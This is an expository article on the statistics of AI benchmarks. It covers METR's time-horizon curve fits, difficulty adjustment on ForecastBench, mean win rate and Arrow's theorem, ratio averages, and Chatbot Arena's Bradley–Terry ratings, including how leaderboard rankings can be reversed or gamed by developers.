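Suppose a model passes 70% of 4-minute tasks and 20% of 4-hour tasks. If it improves to 40% on the long tasks, its 50% horizon rises from 19 to 64 minutes, but its 80% horizon drops from 89 to 41 seconds.

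Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve that can only fall as tasks get longer. METR had kept the simpler curve partly because the 80% horizon began as an afterthought and the suite was too small to support more than a couple of extra parameters. Fitting speed also mattered because the full analysis involves about 300,000 fits, most of them for confidence intervals.

Two real models rank differently at the 50% and 80% horizons. In December 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, the longest it had published, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had 2 hours 53 minutes. At 80%, Opus 4.5 had 27 minutes and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had 32. These figures imply slopes of about 0.58 and 0.82, respectively. METR attributed the gap between Opus 4.5's two horizons to a flatter curve, because the model did relatively well on longer tasks, in an announcement quoted in the forum discussion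 *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*.

Neither model is known to have dominated the other, so this need not be a reversal. Opus 4.5 may really have been less reliable on short tasks and better at long ones. But the curve fit its results poorly. According to a commenter in the same discussion, Opus 4.5 passed about a quarter of the tasks lasting 2 to 4 hours and about half of those lasting 4 to 16 hours, a pattern that a curve that always falls cannot fit. The commenter attributed part of this to the cybersecurity tasks that made up most of the 2-to-4-hour group. Three months before METR's test, the commenter also suggested that removing a model's failures on very short tasks could shorten its 50% horizon.

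The 80% figure was also fragile. METR later enlarged the suite and corrected the regularisation. Metavert lists Opus 4.5's revised 50% horizon as about 4.9 hours, almost unchanged, and its revised 80% horizon as about 49 minutes, an increase of about four fifths.

### Other curves for the same results

Barry tried eleven other ways of relating success to task length. Some changed the shape of the curve, for instance by capping the chance of success at 99.5% to allow for occasional slips. Others minimised squared error, which penalises confident mistakes less, or dropped the formula and smoothed the raw success rates. For Opus 4.6, the highest and lowest reasonable estimates differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Most alternatives shortened the 50% horizon and lengthened the 80% horizon, as one would expect if METR's curve is too shallow.

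Barry tested each curve's predictions by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting the curve to the rest and predicting the missing results. The common slope did best on both squared error and the logarithmic score. Giving each model its own slope apparently added more noise than information. Evaluators can therefore get a monotone ranking without losing predictive accuracy, at least on this suite.

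The common-slope estimate was also less sensitive to the large errors in the human times. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the expert guesses within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are especially likely to be too long, which inflates the horizons of the best models. A rough correction lowered the standard estimate for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7.6, but the common-slope estimate only from about 8.4 hours to 7.9. The correction is very uncertain, so the agreement between the corrected figures is more informative than the figures themselves.

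All these differences are small compared with the uncertainty over which tasks belong in the suite. Using only the tasks that METR has kept private cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model had done very well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the model and does not take the 12-hour figure literally. The fall from 12 hours to 9 is well inside that range. A larger suite of the same kind would reduce sampling error but not the bias from a badly fitting curve.

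### Human time and difficulty for AI

Every version so far measures a task's difficulty by the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption on the same 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They started with the common-slope curve, with log-odds α − β log t, and replaced log t with f(log t), where f is a monotone spline, a smooth function that never decreases. The same f is used for every model. The argument for a fixed slope still applies, because the predicted number of successes must still match the observed number and rises with α.

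The second fit uses item-response theory, which examiners developed to estimate students' abilities and the difficulty of questions together. Each task has a difficulty made up of the value expected from how long it takes people, an effect shared by its task family, and a remainder. If most models fail a task that people finish quickly, the fit can still give it a high difficulty.

This fit also allows the outcomes of repeated attempts at the same task to be correlated. If attempts were independent, the common-slope curve would predict that the attempts all pass or all fail for about 60% of model-task pairs. The actual share was 83%. A 50% chance of success on 2-hour tasks therefore mostly means that the model reliably passes some of them and reliably fails others.

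Nguyen and Fithian compared the fits on held-out task families, using the Brier score, the logarithmic score and two scores that test the 50% and 80% horizons directly. For the 80% horizon, the penalty is 0.8 for each failure on a task shorter than the estimated horizon and 0.2 for each success on a longer one. For the 50% horizon, both penalties are 0.5. These are the single-threshold losses in Schervish's result on proper scores. The four scores and three ways of weighting the tasks gave twelve comparisons. Both new fits did better than the common-slope curve in all twelve, and the common-slope curve did better than METR's standard method in eleven.

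Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI, so a straight line fits badly there. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. For the strongest models, the new curves are nearly the same as the common-slope curve, so they don't help much in deciding whether Opus 4.6's horizon is 8 hours or 12.

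Nguyen and Fithian also found that the abilities α from their item-response fit, once rescaled, nearly matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore reflect general ability at these tasks well, even where it is wrong about the length of task a model can do.

Item-response fits have not produced a consistent estimate of the 80% horizon. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, describes two meanings of the term. The first is the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The second is the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a randomly chosen task. The second is shorter because unusually hard tasks lower the success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated 21 minutes by the first meaning and 48 seconds by the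 second, while METR had published about 15 minutes. In a reply to Moss, Barry described a similar analysis that used the second meaning and gave recent leading models 80% horizons about twice METR's. He suspected that the two analyses differed in how they handled tasks whose human times were only guesses. Because the estimates vary so widely, small differences between models' 80% horizons mean very little.

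### The trend and the end of the suite

METR's main defence is that it designed the measure to track progress over years. Kwa considers the long-run growth rate, one doubling every six to seven months, more important than the exact horizon of any model. The arithmetic supports this, since a rise from 4 minutes to 12 hours is 180-fold, or 7.5 doublings, while the alternative curves lowered recent 50% horizons by at most 35%, or about 0.6 of a doubling. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable. For instance, counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

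The growth rate does depend on the tasks. When METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because older models' horizons dropped and newer models' rose. METR attributed these changes to a slightly different mix of task difficulty. A reliable trend also doesn't help someone choosing between two current models or a developer citing one model's horizon in a risk assessment.

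By May 2026 the suite had too few long tasks to measure the best models precisely. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five of the 228 tasks were that long, and that METR stopped giving precise estimates above the limit. The human times for long tasks were also the least reliable, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks estimated at 8 hours or more.

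METR published a new version on 20 November 2026, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds much longer tasks, and the exponential trend continues. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months. Longer tasks extend the measurable range and also help with the reversal, because they provide more data beyond a strong model's horizon. If each model has its own slope, though, the problem would return whenever a model approached the new limit.

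The update also includes open-ended tasks that a program cannot grade. In one exercise, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of them useful, although newer models came closer to their standard than models from a year earlier.

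## Averages and rankings across many tasks

METR combines task results by fitting a curve to them. Most benchmarks use a simpler method, such as averaging the scores or counting how often each model beats the others. These methods can also rank two models in the wrong order, even when the score on every task is correct.

### Unequal question sets

Suppose models A and B each answer 100 questions, but A gets mostly hard ones and B mostly easy ones.

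| | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 19 of 20 (95%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 59% |
| Model B | 72 of 80 (90%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 80% |

A is better on both kinds of question, yet B's total is 21 points higher. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It disappears if both models get the same mix of questions. A then leads by 5w + 10(1 − w) points, where w is the share of easy questions, and this is positive for any w.

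A developer can produce a similar reversal by leaving out a bad result. In an example from *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023), one model has win rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 on three datasets, and another has 0.8 on all three. The first model's average rises from 0.6 to 0.9 if its developer doesn't report the third dataset, which puts it ahead of the second model.

Forecasting benchmarks have to test different models on different questions, because a question is useless once its answer is in a new model's training data. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, releases 500 new yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are "market questions" from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket, and half are "dataset questions" that a program generates from sources such as economic statistics. The benchmark compares AI systems with superforecasters, people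 with excellent records in earlier tournaments, who last gave forecasts for it in July 2024.

The institute first ranked forecasters by their Brier scores, but Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that this stopped working once forecasters had answered different questions. They replaced it with a difficulty-adjusted score, for which *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula

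adjusted score = b − γ + γ̄,

where b is the forecaster's Brier score on a question, γ is the question's estimated difficulty and γ̄ is the average difficulty.

For example, say lower scores are better, and γ is 0.05 for easy questions and 0.20 for hard ones. One forecaster averages 0.04 on 20 easy questions and 0.18 on 80 hard ones. Another averages 0.06 on 80 easy questions and 0.22 on 20 hard ones. The first does better on both kinds of question, but the raw averages, 0.152 and 0.092, favour the second, who answered more easy ones. Subtracting γ gives −0.018 and +0.012, which puts the first forecaster ahead. Adding γ̄ raises both averages equally, so the order stays the same.

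For market questions on the main leaderboard, γ is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts are due. For dataset questions, the institute fits a statistical model in which each Brier score is the sum of a forecaster effect and a question effect. If the same AI systems score 0.03 worse on new questions than on old ones, the difference is included in the question effects. The institute can therefore compare two forecasters who never answered the same question, provided they are linked through other forecasters by shared questions. GPT-4.5, the best AI system when Bastani and colleagues wrote, shared no questions with the superforecasters, so comparing them depended entirely on such links.

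### When difficulty is not the same for everyone

The adjustment assumes that a hard question worsens every forecaster's expected score by the same amount. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, tested this on 423,396 forecasts for market questions. On questions where the market's Brier score was 0.10 worse, the average forecaster's was only about 0.067 worse. Subtracting the market's full score therefore gives too much credit for answering hard questions.

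Such overcorrection can bring back Simpson's paradox. Suppose the market scores 0.02 on easy questions and 0.22 on hard ones. Forecaster X scores 0.04 and 0.17, and forecaster Y does worse on both, with 0.05 and 0.19. If 80% of X's questions are easy and 80% of Y's are hard, their average differences from the market are +0.006 and −0.018, so Y ranks first.

In the comparison with humans, the error seems to be small. The superforecasters beat the market by an average of 0.0173 on their 57 resolved market questions, and Dominus estimates that their mix of questions changed that figure by only 0.0006. The post also cites the institute's simulations, in which rankings by the adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the true order, against 0.64 for the plain Brier score. So the adjustment is much better than none, even though its main assumption is false.

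In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The institute acknowledged that the comparison relied on an extrapolation that grows less reliable over time, and announced a new round of human forecasts for the autumn. Good Judgment had already raised the problem with the extrapolation in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. It has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' services, but its objection is sound.

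Since March 2026, the leaderboard has shown a "Brier Index", 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the average adjusted Brier score. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced it in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as strictly proper, then withdrew that claim after readers objected. For a single question, the unadjusted index is 100 × (1 − |q − y|), which is the improper linear score. They point out that the index still ranks forecasters in the same order as B, because they average before taking the square root. If they took the root for each question and then averaged, they would rank forecasters by the linear score.

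The index also changes when the question pool does. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts and the outcomes were essentially the same. Dominus traced the drop to γ̄, which had risen by 37% as the pool got harder. In August, the leading AI system, Cassi AI's, had an index of 76.6, one point above the superforecasters' August index but almost four points below their April one. Comparing indexes from different dates can therefore reverse the order.

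### Mean win rate

When every model takes the same tasks, Simpson's paradox cannot occur, but the evaluator still has to combine scores in different units. Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) faced this problem with *HELM Lite*, a Stanford benchmark that covers subjects from school mathematics to translation. They considered it dubious to average different metrics, so they used the mean win rate. A model's win rate on a task is the share of the other models it beats, and its mean win rate is the average over tasks.

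A model's mean win rate can change even when its own results do not. Suppose A beats B on two of three tasks and B beats A on the third. The evaluator then adds two models that lose to both A and B on the first two tasks and rank between them on the third. A's mean win rate stays at 2/3, but B's rises from 1/3 to 7/9, which puts B ahead of A.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
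| A, compared with B only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| B, compared with A only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| A, with two more models | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| B, with two more models | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.78 |

B overtakes A overall. The added models rank below both A and B on the first two tasks, so A stays one place ahead of B there. On the third task they rank between the two, which puts B three places ahead of A instead of one. With only one added model, A and B would tie, as in a similar example in *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models*.

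Neither A nor B changed, so the two orders cannot both be right, although one could argue for either because each model is better at something. Liang and colleagues themselves noted that a mean win rate depends on the full set of models compared. Within a fixed set of models, the measure does respect item-by-item dominance. If one model does at least as well as another on every task, then on each task it beats every model that the other beats, so its mean win rate cannot be lower.

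### What Arrow's theorem implies

If the order of A and B depends only on how each task ranks those two, the method satisfies a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this condition is very hard to meet when combining rankings. Arrow was writing about elections, but the proof applies equally if tasks are the voters and models the candidates. With three or more models, no method can do all of the following for every possible set of task rankings:

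- produce a complete ranking without cycles;
- put A above B whenever every task does;
- satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives;
- avoid simply copying the ranking from one particular task.

Mean win rate fails only the third condition. Without ties, it gives the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each candidate points according to its place in each ranking. Pairwise majority, which puts A above B if A wins on more tasks, satisfies independence but can produce a cycle. If three tasks rank the models ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two of the three tasks.

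The theorem applies only to methods that use the order of the scores and ignore their sizes. A leaderboard that uses such a method can still be stable, for example when all the tasks rank the models in the same order. An arithmetic mean of accuracies uses the sizes of the scores, and it meets all four conditions because each model's mean depends only on its own results. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), a later leaderboard from the group behind HELM Lite, reports mean scores.

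Averaging avoids Arrow's result by treating a point on one task as worth the same as a point on another. This is a strong assumption when one task's scores run from 20% to 80% and another's from 90% to 95%, since the first task will largely determine the ranking. An evaluator might rescale each task so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1, but then each model's score again depends on which other models are included.

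For example, A scores 80 and 60 on two tasks, B scores 70 and 68, and C scores 40 on both. After rescaling, B's average is 0.875 and A's is 0.857. Adding a fourth model with scores of 40 and 0 widens the range on the second task, which raises A's average to 0.941 and leaves B's at 0.875. Fixed endpoints, such as random guessing and a perfect score, would prevent this change.

However, mean win rate has an advantage when developers try to game a benchmark. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to include in a model's training data for the model to reach first place. They studied 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks, and 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. The table gives the median number of tasks across all the models a developer might try to promote.

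| Method | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) | MMLU (57 subjects) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 13 | 16 |
| Mean win rate | 22 | 44.5 |

A model that has memorised a task can outscore the leader on it by 30 or 40 points, which offsets large deficits elsewhere when scores are averaged. It can gain much less on the leader in win rate, because the leader already beats most models on most tasks. An evaluator who worries more about training on the test than about changes in the list of models therefore has a reason to prefer mean win rate. Other methods that use only rankings may not share this advantage. For pairwise majority, the median on BIG-Bench Hard was 12 tasks, slightly lower than for the arithmetic mean.

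### Averages of ratios

Another way to put tasks on a common scale is to divide each result by a reference system's result. Computer engineers did this for decades with running times. Philip Fleming and John Wallace showed in *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (1986) that the arithmetic mean of such ratios can rank computers differently depending on which one is the reference.

Suppose computer X runs one program in 10 seconds and another in 90, while computer Y runs them in 20 and 30 seconds. Lower ratios of running times are better.

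| Average ratio | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, relative to X | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| Arithmetic mean, relative to Y | 1.75 | 1.00 |
| Geometric mean, relative to X | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Geometric mean, relative to Y | 1.22 | 1.00 |

Under the arithmetic mean, each computer ranks first when it is the reference. If a system takes tᵢ seconds on program i and the reference takes rᵢ, the mean adds up tᵢ/rᵢ, so each program gets a weight of 1/rᵢ. Programs that the reference runs quickly therefore count for more. X is fast on the first program, where it does best, so using X as the reference gives that program more weight.

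The geometric mean of the n ratios tᵢ/rᵢ is the nth root of their product, which equals the geometric mean of the tᵢ divided by that of the rᵢ. Changing the reference therefore rescales every system's score by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. For this reason, Fleming and Wallace recommended the geometric mean for normalised results. *PhysicsBench* (Lee, Jeong and Kang, 2026) uses it to combine results across datasets in a leaderboard of engineering models.

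A stable order may still be the wrong one for the user. If P takes 1 second and 1,000 seconds on two programs, and Q takes 10 and 200, P has the better geometric mean (32 seconds against 45). But someone who runs each program once would wait 1,001 seconds with P and 210 with Q. For AI benchmarks, the geometric mean gives great weight to very low scores. A rise from 1% to 2% on one task counts as much as a rise from 40% to 80% on another, and a zero on any task makes the average zero.

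### How much rankings change

On real benchmarks, model rankings differ substantially from task to task. On HELM Lite, GPT-4 had the highest mean win rate, but PaLM 2, Llama 2, Yi and Palmyra models each led on at least one task. GPT-4 Turbo did best on medical exam questions but ranked below GPT-4 overall, partly because it followed the required answer format less reliably.

Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt connected such disagreement to Arrow's theorem in 2024. Gordienko and colleagues describe that work as illustrating a trade-off between diversity and sensitivity, in which a benchmark whose tasks rank models very differently also tends to be more sensitive to irrelevant changes. Users learn more about the models from a varied set of tasks, but the final order depends more on the choice of method.

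Rankings built from pairwise votes also depend on which competitors are included. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) found that for 38% of models, adding or removing another model could raise the model's rank more than removing the same number of random votes. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026), removing one influential competitor moved up to 28 others and shifted ranks by up to 13 places, though the datasets included basketball and tennis as well as AI.

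A ranking can depend as much on the test conditions as on which models are compared. Lee and colleagues ranked 66 models on seven kinds of engineering task, with training sets of different sizes. The top model changed with the amount of training data in six of the seven, and no model led on more than one kind of task. These changes may reflect real differences between methods, since one may learn better from 50 simulations and another from 5,000. A ranking that averaged over both sizes would be a poor guide for an engineer with little data.

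### The case for one number

People usually have to choose a single model, so they will combine the separate scores somehow even if the benchmark doesn't. A formula fixed in advance at least makes the weights public and makes it harder for developers to advertise only the tasks on which their model did well.

A single number is most informative if the tasks largely measure the same ability. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. A statistical model with one general ability plus a specific ability for each benchmark predicted held-out results with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for general ability alone. Leaving out the general ability made the statistical model worse at accounting for how the benchmarks were related. The benchmarks therefore share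 something an overall score can measure, but that score omits real differences between models.

Epoch AI, a research group, publishes an index based on this idea. It compares the index to an IQ test and gives more weight to the benchmarks that are most informative about broad capability. The index is useful for following general progress, but a hospital that needs a model for medical questions should look at scores on medical tasks instead, since a model can gain on the index without improving on those tasks.

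The overall score also reflects who submitted the model. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hardy and colleagues found that the contributor explained about 9% of the variation relevant to rank, more than the model's architecture did. Contributors train and document their models differently, so some of that 9% may reflect real differences in ability. But a small lead in the average is weak evidence of greater general ability, even when every model has answered the same questions.

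## Public leaderboards: Chatbot Arena and noise at the top

Chatbot Arena, the best-known ranking of chatbots, relies on people's votes instead of an answer key. Visitors to the website, which opened in 2023, type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. The operators later renamed the site LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena.

### From votes to ratings

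A plain win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model instead, which dates from 1952. It gives each model a rating R and predicts that A beats B with probability

1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, and a 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning. Suppose A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 75 of 100 against C. The odds are 1.5 and 3, so A's rating is 400 log₁₀ 1.5 = 70 points above B's, and B's is 400 log₁₀ 3 = 191 points above C's. A is therefore 261 points above C and should win 82% of votes against it, even though voters never compared the two.

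With many models, no set of ratings matches every result, so Arena chooses the ratings with the best total logarithmic score on the votes. At the best fit, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, with a tie counting as half a win. If one of a model's losses becomes a win and all other votes stay the same, its rating rises by at least as much as any rival's, so its rank cannot fall. The ratings are therefore monotone in the voters' preferences. A reversal must come from what people vote for, which votes enter the fit, or luck.

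### What voters reward

Voters may prefer a wrong answer if they cannot check it, or an answer that flatters them. The Decoder reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy grew "a bit suspicious" of the ranking when a Gemini model held first place by a wide margin, although it had disappointed him in his own use. He also pointed to other models near the top, often small ones, that had little or no real-world knowledge. These are one person's impressions, but the site's founders measured a related effect.

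LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds answer length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases to the Bradley–Terry fit as style features. Each feature is the difference between the two answers divided by their sum, so a 20-word gap counts much more between answers of 20 and 40 words than between answers of 500 and 520. The fit estimates how much of a model's success comes from style and removes it from the rating. Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249 on the log-odds of winning, eight times the next largest.

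An effect of that size can reverse the ranking of two closely matched models. Suppose A wins 55% of votes against B when their answers are equally long, which is a log-odds of 0.20. If B's answers are usually longer and this adds 0.25 to B's log-odds, A wins only 49% of votes and ranks below B, and collecting more votes does not correct this.

The table shows the ranks of five models in August 2024, before and after the correction for style. The last two columns use only a subset of harder prompts.

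| Model | All prompts | All prompts, style removed | Hard prompts | Hard prompts, style removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| Mistral Large | 16 | 13 | 7 | 7 |

Three models that had tied for sixth place ended up 14 places apart after the correction. The corrected ranking isn't necessarily the right one, though. LMSYS acknowledged that the analysis was observational and that length can correlate with quality, for instance when a model explains its reasoning, in which case the correction removes credit the model deserved. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a later version that also corrects for emojis and emotional tone.

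The table also shows that ranks depend on the type of prompt. Mistral Large was 16th overall but seventh on hard prompts. An overall rating therefore depends on what visitors ask. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 votes from April to July 2025 and found that about 30% of the prompts concerned software development and AI. The question of how many r's are in "strawberry" appeared 205 times. A law firm or a school would have reason to weight the types of prompt differently.

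Some votes contain hardly any information. Jung and colleagues found more than 1,000 prompts that were only greetings, such as "hi there", and voters still picked a winner for 79% of them. If these choices are arbitrary, they narrow the gaps between ratings but do not, on average, change the order, much like random errors in an answer key.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. A version called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" had reached second place on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users noticed that the released model lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the leaderboard version. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the released model ranked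 32nd when the site tested it.

In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental model to appeal to human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and tightened its rules. Meta answered that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

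The ratings may have been right, since voters did prefer the experimental version. The mistake was to treat its rating as the rating of the model people could download. The episode also suggests how much a developer can raise a model's rating by tuning it for voters, although nobody has shown how much of the difference between the two versions was due to style.

### Choosing the best of many variants

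A few weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that some developers had tested many unreleased variants on the site and published only the score of the one they chose. The study counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a competing developer, which also ran private variants for the study.

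Testing more variants raises the expected top score even if the variants are equally good. A model with n votes against evenly matched opponents has a rating with a standard error of about 347/√n points, or 11 points for 1,000 votes. The highest of ten such ratings for equally good variants is on average 1.54 standard errors above their true rating. The table compares a developer that submits several equally good variants with a rival that submits one system of the same quality.

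| Variants submitted | Expected lead, 1,000 votes each | Expected lead, 3,000 votes each | Chance of ranking above the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points | 67% |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points | 91% |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points | 96% |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points | 98% |

With 1,000 votes per system, a developer with ten variants would be expected to outscore a rival whose single system was 10 points better. More votes per variant shrink the lead, but if all eleven systems are equally good, the developer with ten entries is still ten times as likely as the rival to rank first. Fresh votes on the chosen variant remove the advantage if the earlier votes no longer count. If the earlier votes stay in the fit, adding 3,000 fresh votes to 3,000 old ones only halves the bias.

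Singh and colleagues tested this on Chatbot Arena. They submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Arena replied that the intervals for the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it does not answer the criticism, because a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from this noise.

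The size of the benefit is more doubtful. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in a simulation in its summary, but about 50 points from twenty in its main text. Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and estimated the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The table above gives 14 points for that case. A gain of 100 points from ten variants would require their scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than luck produces with 1,000 votes. The variants would have to differ in quality, so part of the gain would be real. Arena makes this point too, arguing that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But "best" here means best liked by Arena's visitors, and a developer who can test only one variant cannot search for it in the same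 way.

### Unequal data and retired models

Developers also receive prompts from the contests their models take part in. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download but whose training data or code may be secret, had together received 29.7%. Arena objected that open models made up 40.9%. Most of the difference is due to definitions, because Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%, and including them raises the 29.7% to 38.6%.

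To test whether Arena data helps, the researchers trained three versions of a small model with different shares of it. On ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from the site, the version with no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against Llama 3.1 8B, and the version with 70% won 49.9%. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, went from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena pointed out that a language model judged the ArenaHard answers instead of people, so the experiment does not measure gains on the real leaderboard. It is still reasonable evidence that a model can get much better at Arena's kind of prompt without improving in general knowledge. Repeated prompts make this easier, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

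Retiring models also biases the ratings, because visitors' questions change over time. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind and 20% on the second. If they met equally often on both, B would win 55% of the time. But if the site retires D while most prompts are still of the first kind, B's recorded win rate against D stays near 90%, which raises B's rating and lowers D's. In the simulation, retiring D also changed the order of the remaining models. The researchers found that the site had almost entirely stopped showing visitors 205 of 243 public models, although it listed only 47 as retired.

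### Changes to the site

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists several fixes. Since July 2025, Arena has given less weight to contests involving models that appear often when it fits the scores, which also widened the published intervals. In September 2025 it began filtering out people with statistically anomalous voting patterns and marking a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until the model has enough fresh votes. In May 2026 it corrected for voters' tendency to favour the answer on the left in one type of contest.

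Arena's April 2026 rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still let developers test several variants and withdraw them, a practice Singh and colleagues had wanted to end. A developer that offers a model on Arena before its public release must now confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Arena says that its weighting keeps the scores unbiased however often it shows each model. The weighting can correct for unequal numbers of votes but not for a retired model's missing results on newer kinds of prompt.

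On Agent Arena, a newer leaderboard that rates models on their behaviour during longer tasks, the formula for one score could itself rank a better model lower. This "steerability" score measured only how often a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. If one model makes 20 mistakes and fixes 16, and another makes 4 and fixes 3, the first scores 80% and the second 75%, even though the first leaves four mistakes unfixed and the second leaves one. In September 2026, Arena changed the score so that getting things right the first time counts. Two weeks later, it replaced its score for recovering from command-line errors, which had given no credit to models that made no errors.

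### How few votes decide first place

More votes reduce the effect of chance on the rankings, but chance can still decide the top places even with tens of thousands of votes. More votes also cannot correct for style, mislabelled versions or missing contests.

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that deleting two votes, 0.003% of the data, changed Arena's leader from one version of GPT-4 to another. The new leader had lost both votes to much weaker models, one to Vicuna-13B and the other to StripedHyena-Nous-7B. Such upsets count heavily because a vote moves the ratings in proportion to the gap between the result and the prediction. If a model has a 90% chance of winning, a loss moves the ratings nine times as much as a win.

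*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* also tested reversed and added votes. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, deleting five, reversing three or adding nine was enough to displace the leader. These numbers are upper limits on the minimum needed, because the search may not find the smallest possible set. The leader in Vision Arena, which covers questions about images, was harder to displace. It took 50 deletions or 25 reversals among 29,849 votes, and adding up to 5% more votes was not enough.

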